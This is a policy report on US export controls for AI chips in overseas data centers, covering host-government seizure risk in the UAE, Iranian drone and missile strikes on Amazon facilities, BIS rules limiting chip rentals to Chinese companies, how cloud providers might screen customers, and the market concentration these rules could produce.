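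Friendly, democratic countries sometimes take control of foreign companies too. In September 2025, the Dutch government used an emergency law to give itself power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, without taking ownership of it. The government feared that production and technology would move to China. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which threatened European carmakers with shortages, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. The case shows how quickly a trading partner can respond to such a decision with economic pressure.

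### What might deter the UAE

The United States could retaliate more forcefully than China did. Almost all of the UAE's access to advanced chips depends on Nvidia, and AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Much of the software that runs on the chips is also American.

China could not easily replace these supplies in 2025. Just Security reported projections that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would make about 400,000 Huawei AI chips that year, probably too few for China's own needs. The first planned deployment of such chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000. The threat of an American cutoff would weaken if Chinese companies could make enough good chips to export.

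The UAE also has valuable investments within reach of American courts. EnterpriseAM reports that MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that Core42 is expanding its New York site from 18 to 60 megawatts. If the UAE seized an American data center, it could lose these investments, and it could also lose American military support while Iran was still threatening it.

But the host has leverage too. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that if much of the American AI industry came to depend on sites abroad, host governments could use that dependence in a diplomatic dispute, and that moving the data centers would be expensive. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funded the project behind this paper, and Google builds data centers abroad.

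Washington also cannot threaten to cut off supplies it has already stopped. Russia kept the planes after Western sanctions had ended the leases and banned exports of parts. If the United States stopped all chips and software for the UAE during a dispute, the UAE would have less to lose by seizing what was already there. Applying pressure gradually and leaving the UAE a way to recover its access would be safer.

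### Orders to the operator

Most governments can get much of what they want from a company without military force. Brookings notes that host governments may have the legal power to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies' laws may conflict with American interests.

The UAE might, for example, order Microsoft to hand over a dissident's files or to keep serving an Emirati company that the United States had sanctioned. Microsoft would have to violate either Emirati or American law. Its executives could face prosecution in the United States, and its local employees could face arrest in the UAE. The order might also forbid Microsoft to tell anyone about it, including BIS.

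Microsoft can limit what data it is able to hand over to the host government. If the customer alone holds the encryption keys, Microsoft can provide only unreadable files. If only administrators in the United States can open customers' accounts, a manager in Abu Dhabi can truthfully say he is unable to carry out an order for data. The government could still put pressure on Microsoft itself.

That pressure becomes more effective after the company has built its data center. *AI Data Center Buildout*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, explains that a company can choose another country before it commits its money, but it cannot easily move a campus that depends on a particular power connection, water supply and set of permits. The UAE, for example, could delay the permit for Microsoft's next building without formally threatening the company.

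An investment treaty may let a foreign company take the host government to international arbitration. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which was advertising its services to investors, says companies have used treaty protections against the arbitrary loss of permits as well as outright seizures. But the usual remedy is money rather than the return of the property, and some treaties make exceptions for security measures. The United States has no bilateral investment treaty with the UAE, so Microsoft might have to bring any claim through a subsidiary in a country that does.

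Chip safeguards offer little protection if the host country orders a data center to rent out computing power because, as CSIS points out, computing power can be diverted even when the hardware is secure. The issuer of the chips' usage license could refuse to renew it, but only if it learned of the order. Stopping the chips could also cut off other customers who share them.

### Government promises and data embassies

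The United States could ask host governments to promise not to seize data centers or secretly compel their operators. Under the 2024 validated end user program, which BIS has since abolished for data centers, officials considered a host government's more general assurances about the safe use of the technology. According to Transformer, an AI policy publication, the researcher Tim Fist hoped the program could lead to an international "chips-for-peace" arrangement, in which countries would accept safeguards in return for chips.

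When BIS gave the UAE easier access to chips in July 2026, the UAE appeared to make no new security commitments in return, according to Just Security. Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would become an American company, mostly owned by American investors. This could give Washington more power over G42, but it does not commit the UAE to leaving Microsoft's or Oracle's machines alone.

A useful agreement would require the host to tell the US government about any legal order to the operator. It would also name a neutral court to settle disputes and let the operator remove or disable its chips during one. The host could still break the agreement, but it could not claim to have misunderstood it.

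Some commentators have suggested making American-run sites "data embassies". The best-known data embassy belongs to Estonia, which keeps copies of important government data in Luxembourg. Under a 2017 agreement, Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission.

Just Security describes Gulf proposals under which data stored at the sites would be subject to American jurisdiction. It was unclear whether US officials had adopted the idea or whether local partners would accept it. The arrangement would give Microsoft a legal reason to refuse an Emirati order. But Estonia uses its data embassy for its own government's data, whereas Microsoft's sites also serve Emirati ministries and hospitals, whose records the UAE has little reason to put under American law. A data embassy that covered only the halls where American companies kept their own models might be easier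 to agree on.

Legal immunity also depends on the host's willingness to respect it. International law protected the US embassy in Tehran, but Iranian militants took it over in 1979 and held its staff hostage for more than a year.

Cloud customers in the Gulf are now asking for something similar, mainly because they worry that someone might bomb the data center. Cormac Watters, an Oracle executive, said they want to know who has the "big kill switch", according to The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026). They are also discussing a "digital embassy", which would let them move a cloud service from Abu Dhabi to another country while keeping legal control over it. Watters said this was already possible, though banks and some other customers would need approval from their regulators.

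### Iran's attacks on Amazon

On March 1, 2026, the day after the regional war began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the UAE, and another drone damaged a third facility in Bahrain when it exploded nearby. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from fire suppression systems added to the damage. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscaler, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iranian state media claimed that the Bahrain facility supported American military and intelligence operations, Brookings reports.

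Amazon divides each cloud region into at least three availability zones, groups of data centers far enough apart that a fire or power failure should not affect more than one. But the zones in a region are within 100 kilometers of each other, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), so an enemy with long-range drones can attack several at once. The March strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took that entire cloud region offline.

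Amazon at first expected to reconnect one of the UAE zones within several hours of power returning. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that Amazon admitted on September 15 that it could not recover data stored only in that zone or only in Bahrain. Amazon had advised customers to move to other regions after the first strikes, and most had done so before the losses became permanent. It is replacing equipment in the UAE and plans to give an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

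Iran claimed another attack on July 21, saying it had destroyed Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nobody could independently verify the claim, according to Altawell (2026), *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, though Just Security describes the strike as fact.

AI data centers are potential targets too. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of its purported location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. In October, the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and companies in the region not to give land, energy or money to AI companies that helped Iran's enemies, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying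 the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

The attacks have not stopped construction, but they have made it less attractive. Just Security describes a model in which the war delays a UAE data center by six months, raises construction costs, excluding computing equipment, by 10 percent, and adds a yearly insurance premium of 0.5 percent of capital spending. Under these assumptions, returns would probably fall below those from building in the United States. For the $30 billion Stargate UAE cluster, the insurance would cost about $150 million a year.

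Neither an American operator's guards and fences nor location checks on chips can stop a missile, but the operator and the checks can both help account for the hardware afterward. Chips that burned and chips stolen by salvage workers would all stop responding to location checks, so the operator would need to match the wreckage with its inventory. If someone later connected a stolen chip to the internet, a location check might expose it.

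The UAE is considering spreading its planned 5-gigawatt campus across the country, putting some buildings underground and adding air defenses, according to Reuters. G42 says work is going as planned. If the chips were spread out, a missile or a small group of soldiers could disable fewer of them at once. But operators would have more buildings to guard, and the most demanding training runs could become harder because they need fast connections between chips.

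The risk of attack could also make inspections harder. Oracle is reluctant to say where all its Gulf data centers are because it does not want to help attackers find them, Watters told The National. That is a good reason not to publish the addresses, but BIS cannot inspect the chips unless Oracle gives it the locations in confidence.

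## Cloud providers as enforcers of the rules on who may rent

A Chinese company can use the chips in an American-run data center in Johor without stealing them if the operator rents them to it. BIS explicitly restricted such rentals in November 2026, but it mostly relies on the operator to recognize prohibited customers and turn down their business.

### Section 744.24

Section 744.24 of the export regulations requires suppliers to get an export license if they know that a foreign data center will give companies from embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. A company counts as being from an embargoed country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Katten lists 24 countries besides Macau, including Russia and Iran, but the main target is China.

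The limit is about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824), or 7.6 percent of a 10,000-chip cluster. For Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is about 330 chips.

The limit caps how much computing power a customer can use at once, but not for how long. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. A customer with 758 H100s could use that much chip time in about five months without exceeding the limit. V3 is now far behind the best models, but it was strong when it came out.

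BIS adds up a company's access across data centers that share work, which could include much of a hyperscaler's network. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power they rent to restricted customers from the rest.

The rule does not clearly settle whether a provider must add up the chips rented by different customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s from Microsoft, neither exceeds the limit alone, but together they do. A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of three providers whose data centers are not linked, and no provider would see the total.

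The rule also covers indirect customers. If a Singaporean startup rents 800 H100s to train a model for a bank in Shanghai, the data center's suppliers need an export license, as they would if the bank had rented the chips itself. Supplying a finished model to a Chinese company can also trigger the requirement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer therefore expects providers to need information about their customers' customers, and existing contracts may not give them the right to it.

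Under US export rules, a supplier "knows" about a forbidden use even if it is only aware that the use is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers therefore have to ask data centers about their customers. But when Nvidia sells chips to Microsoft, the answers come from Microsoft, which also wants those customers' business.

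### What the rule requires of American providers

Section 744.24 has no exception for foreign data centers run by American companies, according to WilmerHale. Microsoft can bring chips into Malaysia without the export license that a Japanese company would need, but it must still comply with the limit on Chinese customers.

If Microsoft later rents 1,000 H100s in Johor to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs an export license. An operator is responsible even if another company imported the chips.

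BIS may not have the legal authority to regulate all of this. It previously advised that selling computing power was not subject to export controls, because the provider did not send the user any goods, software or technology. It also supported the stalled Remote Access Security Act, which would have expanded its authority. WilmerHale considers BIS's authority for some parts of the rule unclear, so a provider might challenge a penalty in court. BIS's authority would be clearer if the provider had shipped new chips to a site it knew was serving a forbidden customer, because regulating shipments is the agency's ordinary work.

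An older control can be stricter at small sites. BIS maintains that suppliers already needed an export license if a Chinese company remotely used more than 50 percent of a data center's computing power. At a site with 1,000 H100s, a Chinese company would cross that line with 501 chips. BIS encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments contestable.

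Shortly before BIS released the new rule, Nvidia told data center operators that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* in Tom's Hardware. An operator that applied that share to a cluster of 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times the limit in section 744.24. Meeting Nvidia's condition would therefore not be enough to comply with the law.

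Providers that already rented a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have until February 17, 2027, to obtain an export license. Applying by then is not enough. Providers without a license must stop renting to those companies or "face future export restrictions". BIS has not defined "significant volume" for this purpose, though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the same threshold of 12 million TPP.

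Under the rule, BIS will consider applications for large rentals to Chinese companies case by case, whereas it applies a presumption of denial to most direct sales to them. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to rent chips that it could not buy.

It can also rent an unlimited number for a commercial recommender system, such as software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. The system must do nothing else, and software that generates text, images or other content does not qualify. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and how the supplier checked it. Katten warns that the rule's preamble seems to contradict this exemption by requiring an export license for existing recommender customers after 90 days.

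### Chinese companies that have rented American chips

Chinese companies have rented advanced chips abroad for years, often lawfully or at least without clearly breaking the rules as providers understood them. Some of the best evidence about American providers comes from Chinese procurement documents that Reuters reviewed in 2024. According to one, Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) through an intermediary on an Amazon Web Services account with access to A100s and H100s. Amazon said it complied with US law. The sum was far too small to rent anything close to 758 H100s for long.

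Press reports have also described ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, as a large renter of Nvidia chips from Oracle. These reports rely partly on unnamed sources and do not show that Oracle broke any law.

Two reports by The Wall Street Journal describe larger rentals from providers in other countries. In June 2025, it reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and used about 300 rented servers, which would contain about 2,400 chips at eight per server. The Chinese company had first signed the contract through a subsidiary in Singapore, but the data center asked it to use a Malaysian company instead because that might attract less attention. In November 2025, the newspaper reported that a Shanghai company had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. If each chip had the B200's TPP, their combined TPP would be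 about seven times the present limit.

The Malaysian case is more worrying because the provider apparently helped its customer look less Chinese. This does not mean Microsoft would do the same, but BIS cannot assume that every provider wants to find out who its customers really are.

The allegations about Megaspeed are harder to interpret. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), citing The Hill, describes it as a data center business. Smuggling chips into China would be diversion, while keeping them in Southeast Asia and renting them to Chinese companies would be a problem of access, and whether that was legal before November 2026 is disputed. Neither allegation has been established. The US government wanted to put Megaspeed on a restricted list, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), but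 that would not prove either one.

Tom's Hardware also reports that Nvidia's B300 chips were found in a data center used by China Telecom, a state-owned company. Its article does not identify the chips' owner or the data center's location. The discovery could be evidence of smuggling, renting or both, but it does not show that an American provider was involved.

### How a provider could check a customer

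Suppose a year-old company in Singapore asks Microsoft for 700 H100s in Johor for 12 months. At $3 per chip per hour, the company would pay about $18 million. The request is just under the limit, which is a reason to look closely but doesn't prove wrongdoing.

Microsoft would first identify the company from its registration papers and its directors' passports, and check the names against US blacklists. It should also find out whether the company has an office, employees and a product, because genuine papers alone prove little. In the Malaysian case, the new company reportedly had three Malaysian directors.

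The next step is to trace the customer's ownership. The legal test concerns headquarters and ultimate parents, but Holland & Knight notes that BIS also wants suppliers to ask about indirect control. A company can move its headquarters and replace its directors while the same people continue to fund it. Megaspeed was part of a Chinese video game company until 2023, according to The New York Times. A provider considering such a customer should ask who lent it money and who can replace its managers, as well as who its registered shareholders are.

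Payment can confirm or contradict these answers. If the Singaporean company has no revenue and an unknown firm in Hong Kong pays the first invoice, Microsoft should ask why. The explanation might be innocent, such as an investor paying on the startup's behalf, and Microsoft could check it by asking for the investment agreement.

Resale is harder to check. The company might honestly describe itself as a cloud business and then rent all 700 chips to one customer in Shenzhen. Katten recommends contracts that forbid use by restricted companies and allow the provider to audit, suspend or drop the customer. Microsoft could also require a list of subcustomers renting more than, say, 50 chips. It would have to verify some of the names itself, because a dishonest reseller could invent them.

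Finally, Microsoft would compare the customer's actual use with its application. A salesperson who stands to earn a commission should not decide whether a discrepancy matters.

### What a provider can see without reading customers' data

A cloud company can see its servers' electricity use and network traffic, when each customer's chips are busy, and which network addresses people log in from. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers could use this kind of information to help enforce AI rules without inspecting customers' data.

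Large training runs often keep many chips busy for weeks and send a lot of data between servers. Chatbot use tends to rise and fall with the time of day where the users are, and more of the traffic goes outside the data center. If the Singaporean company claimed to run a shopping chatbot but used all 700 chips at full power for six weeks, Microsoft would have a good reason to ask what the company was training.

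These patterns would not show whether the model was for a Singaporean shop or the Chinese military. Logins from Shenzhen would be more revealing, but the customer could hide them by routing its connection through another country. A provider is more likely to catch several front companies working together, for example because their administrators log in from the same IP addresses or the same account pays their bills. It could then add up the computing power they rent.

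The recommender exemption is especially hard to monitor. Recommender systems also need training, so a long period of heavy use would not prove that the customer was secretly building a chatbot. Microsoft could ask to inspect the software, but the customer might object that this would expose its trade secrets.

### Rental income and penalties

Many providers advertised H100s at $2 to $4 per hour in 2025. At $3 per hour, renting 1,000 of them for a year would cost a forbidden customer $26.3 million (1,000 × 8,760 hours × $3). If the provider kept 30 percent after its costs, its profit would be $7.9 million.

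For each violation, BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to about $375,000 (as of 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It is unclear how BIS would value a rental, but twice the rent would be $52.6 million. Willful violations are also crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million each and up to 20 years in prison.

Companies often settle for much less than the maximum. In 2023, Microsoft agreed to pay the Treasury Department about $3 million for sales worth $12.1 million to customers, some of them under sanctions, in places such as Iran and Russia. The legal maximum was more than $400 million, but Microsoft had reported the violations itself. The same year, the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million for sales to Huawei. BIS estimated that this was more than twice Seagate's profit from those sales.

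The table applies these penalties to the rental. The last column shows the probability of getting caught above which the provider would expect to lose money.

| Penalty | Amount | Chance of getting caught at which the rental stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the sales, as in Microsoft's settlement | $6.6 million | It would pay even if the provider was certain to be caught |
| Twice the profit, roughly as in Seagate's settlement | $15.8 million | 50 percent |
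| Twice the rent | $52.6 million | 15 percent |

The calculation assumes that the chips would otherwise sit idle. If a lawful customer is waiting to rent them at the same price, the forbidden customer adds nothing to the provider's income. A provider as short of capacity as Microsoft was in the UAE in 2025 therefore has little to gain from a risky customer, while a new provider with large loans and many unrented chips has much more reason to accept one.

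Employees can also have something to gain. A sum of $26.3 million could matter a great deal to a local sales manager, even though it would hardly matter to Microsoft, which had more than $280 billion in revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. According to the Treasury Department, after Microsoft turned down a customer linked to a Russian company under sanctions, employees at its Russian subsidiary used a pseudonym to arrange orders for it. Microsoft's screening also missed customers because it did not combine information from different databases and because Microsoft sold through resellers without always knowing who the final customer was.

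### What banks have missed and whom they have refused

Governments have long relied on banks to look for criminals among their own customers. US law requires banks to identify customers, watch for suspicious transactions and report them to the Treasury Department. Banks that neglect these duties can face penalties much larger than Microsoft's.

Banks still miss a lot of money laundering. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors found that it had failed to monitor 92 percent of its transactions by value over six years, while managers limited spending on compliance. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 percent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That estimate is rough, and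 the police and courts share responsibility for the low rate.

Banks also flag a lot of activity that investigators do not pursue. In 2018, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, reported that 19 of them had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Investigators followed up on a median of about 4 percent of the reports. The institute wanted looser rules and had a reason to emphasize waste, but even useful screening produces many false alarms if few customers are criminals.

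Suppose 10 of a cloud company's 1,000 large customers are Chinese fronts, and its check flags 90 percent of the fronts but also 5 percent of the other customers. The check would flag 9 fronts and about 50 lawful customers. If the company refused everyone flagged, more than four out of five refusals would be mistakes.

Banks have sometimes found it easier to refuse whole groups of customers than to investigate each one. In a 2018 report, the US Government Accountability Office estimated that about 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border limited or did not offer accounts to customers they considered a high risk for money laundering. A cloud provider in Malaysia could similarly turn away every company with a Chinese-born founder. This would unfairly hurt lawful businesses, but the provider would lose only a few customers, so it might not notice the harm.

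Cloud companies have an advantage over banks, however. A large bank has millions of customers to check, while a single customer renting 758 H100s for a year pays a cloud provider about $20 million, enough to justify spending weeks investigating it. BIS could also borrow from the bank rules by having providers report suspicious requests to it, so that a front company refused by Microsoft could not just go to Oracle.

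### The providers' reply

American providers can reply that they risk much more than a fine, including prosecution at home and the loss of access to future chips. A provider caught serving the Chinese military would also embarrass its other customers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Defense Department cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and they hope to win more such work.

This gives providers a strong reason not to knowingly accept a large forbidden customer. It gives them less reason to check customers carefully, because managers may not expect to lose a contract over a reseller they never investigated. The Defense Department, for example, did not drop Microsoft over its engineers in China. BIS could give providers more reason to check carefully by publishing its penalties and by testing providers with fake applications from front companies.

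Cloud companies have also resisted mandatory checks. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report foreigners who used their services for large AI training runs. Industry groups objected to the cost and the effect on their business abroad, and the department did not finalize the proposal before the Biden administration ended. A company may want to keep out Chinese front companies and still oppose a rule that makes signing up harder for everyone.

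### Chip safeguards and rented chips

Chip safeguards add little protection against secret rentals because the rented chip can still pass its location checks and attestation. A usage license could stop such a rental, but only if the license issuer learned about the customer from someone else.

Chips that kept signed records of their work could help an auditor check an operator's claim that, for example, 1,000 of them had been idle for a month. The records would not identify the customer, though, and the counters on today's chips are not secure enough to rely on against a determined operator.

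## Concentration of chip exports in a few American firms

BIS relies on American cloud companies to guard their chips abroad and turn away forbidden customers, and it lets these companies get chips more easily than their competitors can. A few large American companies already dominate the market, and the export rules could make it more concentrated.

### Who owns the chips and who rents them out

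Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That leaves about a quarter for everyone else, including xAI, the cloud provider CoreWeave, and other companies in Europe and Asia.

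These are estimates based on company disclosures, analysts' figures and press reports. They measure who owns computing power rather than who uses it, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch has not broken the figures down by location, so they don't show how much of the computing power in the UAE or Malaysia belongs to the five companies.

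Cloud revenue is less concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon received 26 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Amazon's share had fallen three percentage points in a year, while Google's had risen three. Oracle had 4 percent, xAI (now part of SpaceX) 3 percent and CoreWeave 2 percent, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

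Synergy finds that fast-growing neoclouds are taking market share from many established providers. But its chief analyst, John Dinsdale, predicts that many newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that the industry will consolidate. AI services make up only about a third of the market Synergy measures, so providers' shares of the AI chip rental market could be quite different. Synergy's figures also end before BIS's November rule took effect.

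### Three ways of admitting companies

BIS has used three designs since 2024 to decide which data center companies can receive chips without a separate export license for each shipment.

| Design | Who is left out | What it costs to get in | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named list (UAE) | Companies other than eight American ones, G42 and Core42 | A successful application, with no published security standard | The Commerce secretary, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser |
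| Exemption for American companies (Malaysia and four other countries) | Companies without an American headquarters or parent | Monthly reports from the exporter | Nobody in advance |
| Open standard (the 2024 program) | Companies from embargoed countries or whose governments would not give assurances | A security plan, a list of customers, inspections and reports twice a year | Four departments, unanimously |

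The named list is the best design for the companies already on it. CoreWeave, an American company and one of the world's ten largest cloud providers, would have to apply to join the list before it could receive chips in the UAE without an export license. It would get an answer within 35 days, but it would not know what it had to prove, because the Federal Register gives no separate test for chips. It does give a test for the list's other privilege, easier access to military and industrial goods, for which BIS considers US interests and the applicant's compliance record. BIS did not analyze the rule's effect on small businesses because the law did not require it to.

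Customers in the UAE cannot choose from every company on the list. Epoch notes that Meta has no cloud division, and Apple does not rent out AI chips.

Companies that get export licenses earlier can also gain an advantage over those that get them later. Semafor reported that Microsoft had its licenses by September 2025, while G42 was still waiting that November. An Emirati business that needed more computing power in the meantime had a good reason to choose Microsoft, and it might not move to G42 later.

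G42 could lose its place on the list in April 2027 if it has not become a US company by then. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) interprets this as having its headquarters in the United States. If G42 moved, Emirati customers could still rent from it, but the list would no longer include any company based in the UAE. Microsoft also owns a stake in G42, which makes G42 a less independent competitor than it looks.

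The exemption in Malaysia and the four other countries is much better for small American companies because it does not depend on size. Synergy's list of the fastest-growing smaller providers includes the American companies CoreWeave and Crusoe, along with Nebius, based in Amsterdam, and Nscale, based in London. CoreWeave and Crusoe can receive chips in Johor without an export license, while Nebius and Nscale need one even if their security is better.

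A Malaysian cloud company could escape the license requirement by selling itself to an American one. The exemption therefore gives American companies a reason to buy Asian competitors, and their owners a reason to sell. The rule is only a few weeks old, so this is a prediction.

The 2024 program was the most open, because G42 or Nebius could apply on the same terms as Microsoft. But complying with it took a larger share of a small company's revenue. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company must spend $2 million a year on compliance staff, records and security reviews. If it rents out 1,000 H100s at $3 an hour each, that is 7.6 percent of its revenue. If it rents out 100,000, it is less than 0.1 percent. Some costs would grow with the number of sites, but a large company could spread most of them over many more chips.

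The companies did not expect an open standard to help everyone equally. Oracle's *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024) described validated data centers as those "owned and operated by a U.S. cloud hyperscaler", although BIS's published criteria did not require an American owner.

The November rule requires suppliers to ask about customer checks, which are another fixed cost. Microsoft already employs people to do these checks, while a new provider with 20 customers would have to hire staff for them.

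### Customers who rarely switch

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has investigated the effects of two companies dominating the cloud, though competition authorities have not studied the effects of chip export rules. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that Microsoft and Amazon each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, while Google had 5 to 10 percent.

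The CMA found that less than 1 percent of customers change providers each year. Those who switch often have to pay egress fees to move their data out, and may have to rewrite software that works only on one company's cloud. New providers also face high costs, because they must buy land, buildings and servers that they could not easily resell if the business failed. For several years, Microsoft and Amazon had earned returns well above their cost of capital.

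The CMA concluded that competition was not working well, but it did not calculate how much customers were overpaying. As an illustration, it said that if prices were 5 percent higher than in a competitive market, UK customers would pay about £500 million too much each year.

Microsoft and Amazon rejected the findings, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’*. Civo, a smaller provider, welcomed them. Simon Hansford, a Civo executive, called the UK market "broken, anti-competitive" in the company's *Cloud services investigation* (2025). Civo would gain customers if it were easier to leave Microsoft and Amazon.

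The CMA's findings apply only partly to the Gulf and Southeast Asia. The CMA said that renting out AI chips was not yet having much effect on competition in the wider cloud market, partly because most of the customers were AI developers. A developer training a model for three months can change providers more easily than a bank that has run its accounts on Azure for ten years. But many of Microsoft's customers in the UAE are more like the bank, because they are ministries and companies that use ordinary cloud services along with AI.

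Regulators can reduce some of the costs of switching cloud providers. Under pressure from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Microsoft and Amazon agreed to drop egress fees, which they charge for moving data out of their clouds, for UK customers who switch, and to lower them for customers who use several clouds, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). The CMA has not yet established whether this will give customers more choice. Abolishing egress fees in Johor would also do little to help customers switch if the competing provider could not get chips.

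### Who objected to the 2025 rule

The AI Diffusion Rule favored companies from the United States and 18 other places, but some of them attacked it. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, predicted in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) that the rule would be among the most destructive "to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". Oracle could have applied for universal status under the rule.

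Oracle had commercial reasons to object. Under the 7 percent limit for each country outside the favored group, smaller companies had smaller quotas. A company with 20,000 H100s could have put 1,400 of them in Malaysia, while one with a million could have put 70,000 there. Oracle had a much smaller cloud business than Amazon, and had announced plans in October 2024 to invest more than $6.5 billion in Malaysia.

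Oracle's stated objections were broader. It complained about reporting duties and, like Microsoft's Brad Smith, warned that China could repeat Huawei's success in telecom. After BIS published the rule, Oracle's *America Last* (2025) objected that BIS was regulating the commercial cloud worldwide and had not consulted the industry.

Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", according to Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025). In its statement, Nvidia praised the first Trump administration for letting American companies "compete and win on merit". Nvidia sells chips to cloud companies of every size and nationality, so any quota could reduce its sales. Two trade groups, one for chip companies and one for makers of chip-making tools, also complained to President Biden, according to Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move,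 Lauds Trump Actions* (2025).

Foreign governments worried about access to chips. The rule set limits on chip purchases by 17 of the 27 EU members, including Poland. The European Commission said it was concerned and argued that the United States would benefit from letting the whole EU buy chips without limits. The Commission had a direct interest, because the rule would have made it easier for a company to build a large cluster in Germany than in Poland.

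All of these objections were predictions about a rule that BIS never enforced. None of the companies could show how many customers it had lost.

### Whether a few large operators are easier to supervise

Supporters of concentration can argue that BIS has few inspectors and can watch eight companies better than 80. This is partly true, but counting the chips might not be less work.

Suppose a million chips are abroad, and BIS wants a 95 percent chance of noticing if any one operator loses 125 of them. Inspectors must check about 24,000 chips in total, whether eight operators have 125,000 chips each (about 3,000 checks per operator) or 80 operators have 12,500 each (about 300 checks per operator).

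BIS would also save time by learning how eight companies, rather than 80, record repairs and approve customers. With fewer customer lists to compare, it could more easily catch a Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of three providers.

When a few providers serve most customers, one failure can cause widespread disruption. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's Virginia cloud region disrupted apps, banks and government websites in several countries. The CMA warns that customers find it hard to guard against such failures by spreading their systems over several clouds. If BIS admits only a few companies to a country, customers there also have fewer alternatives when one fails, and the remaining providers may not have enough spare chips for all of them.

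BIS could also find it harder to punish a provider that many people depend on. If it stopped Microsoft from receiving chips in the UAE, it would hurt Emirati hospitals and ministries as well as Microsoft. Cutting off a company with 1 percent of the market would cause much less disruption. Microsoft may know this and therefore have less reason to fear losing access to chips.

A few large companies can also afford to spend a lot on influencing the rules. Oracle's *How We Win* (June 2026) attacked a bill that, by Oracle's account, would have banned cloud services for all Chinese customers. Oracle would lose business under such a ban. The November rule exempts recommender systems, which suits Oracle better if it does rent chips to TikTok's parent, but this does not prove that Oracle's lobbying worked. BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule does not prove it either, since Nvidia and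 foreign governments had also opposed that rule.

The effect of concentration on security depends on what the United States is trying to protect. Suppose every provider has a 5 percent chance each year of a serious breach, independent of the others. With eight equally large providers, the chance of at least one breach is 34 percent, and each breach exposes an eighth of the chips. With 80 providers, the chance rises to 98 percent, but each breach exposes only about 1 percent of the chips. The average share of chips exposed is the same in both cases, but a very large loss is much more likely with eight providers.

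Having fewer providers makes model weights safer, because a thief needs only one copy. A developer that stored the same model with all 80 providers would almost certainly have it stolen within a year, compared with a 34 percent chance if it used all eight. In practice, developers would store their best models with only a few providers. Large companies can also spend more on security, though they attract more capable attackers, as in the 2023 attack on Microsoft's cloud.

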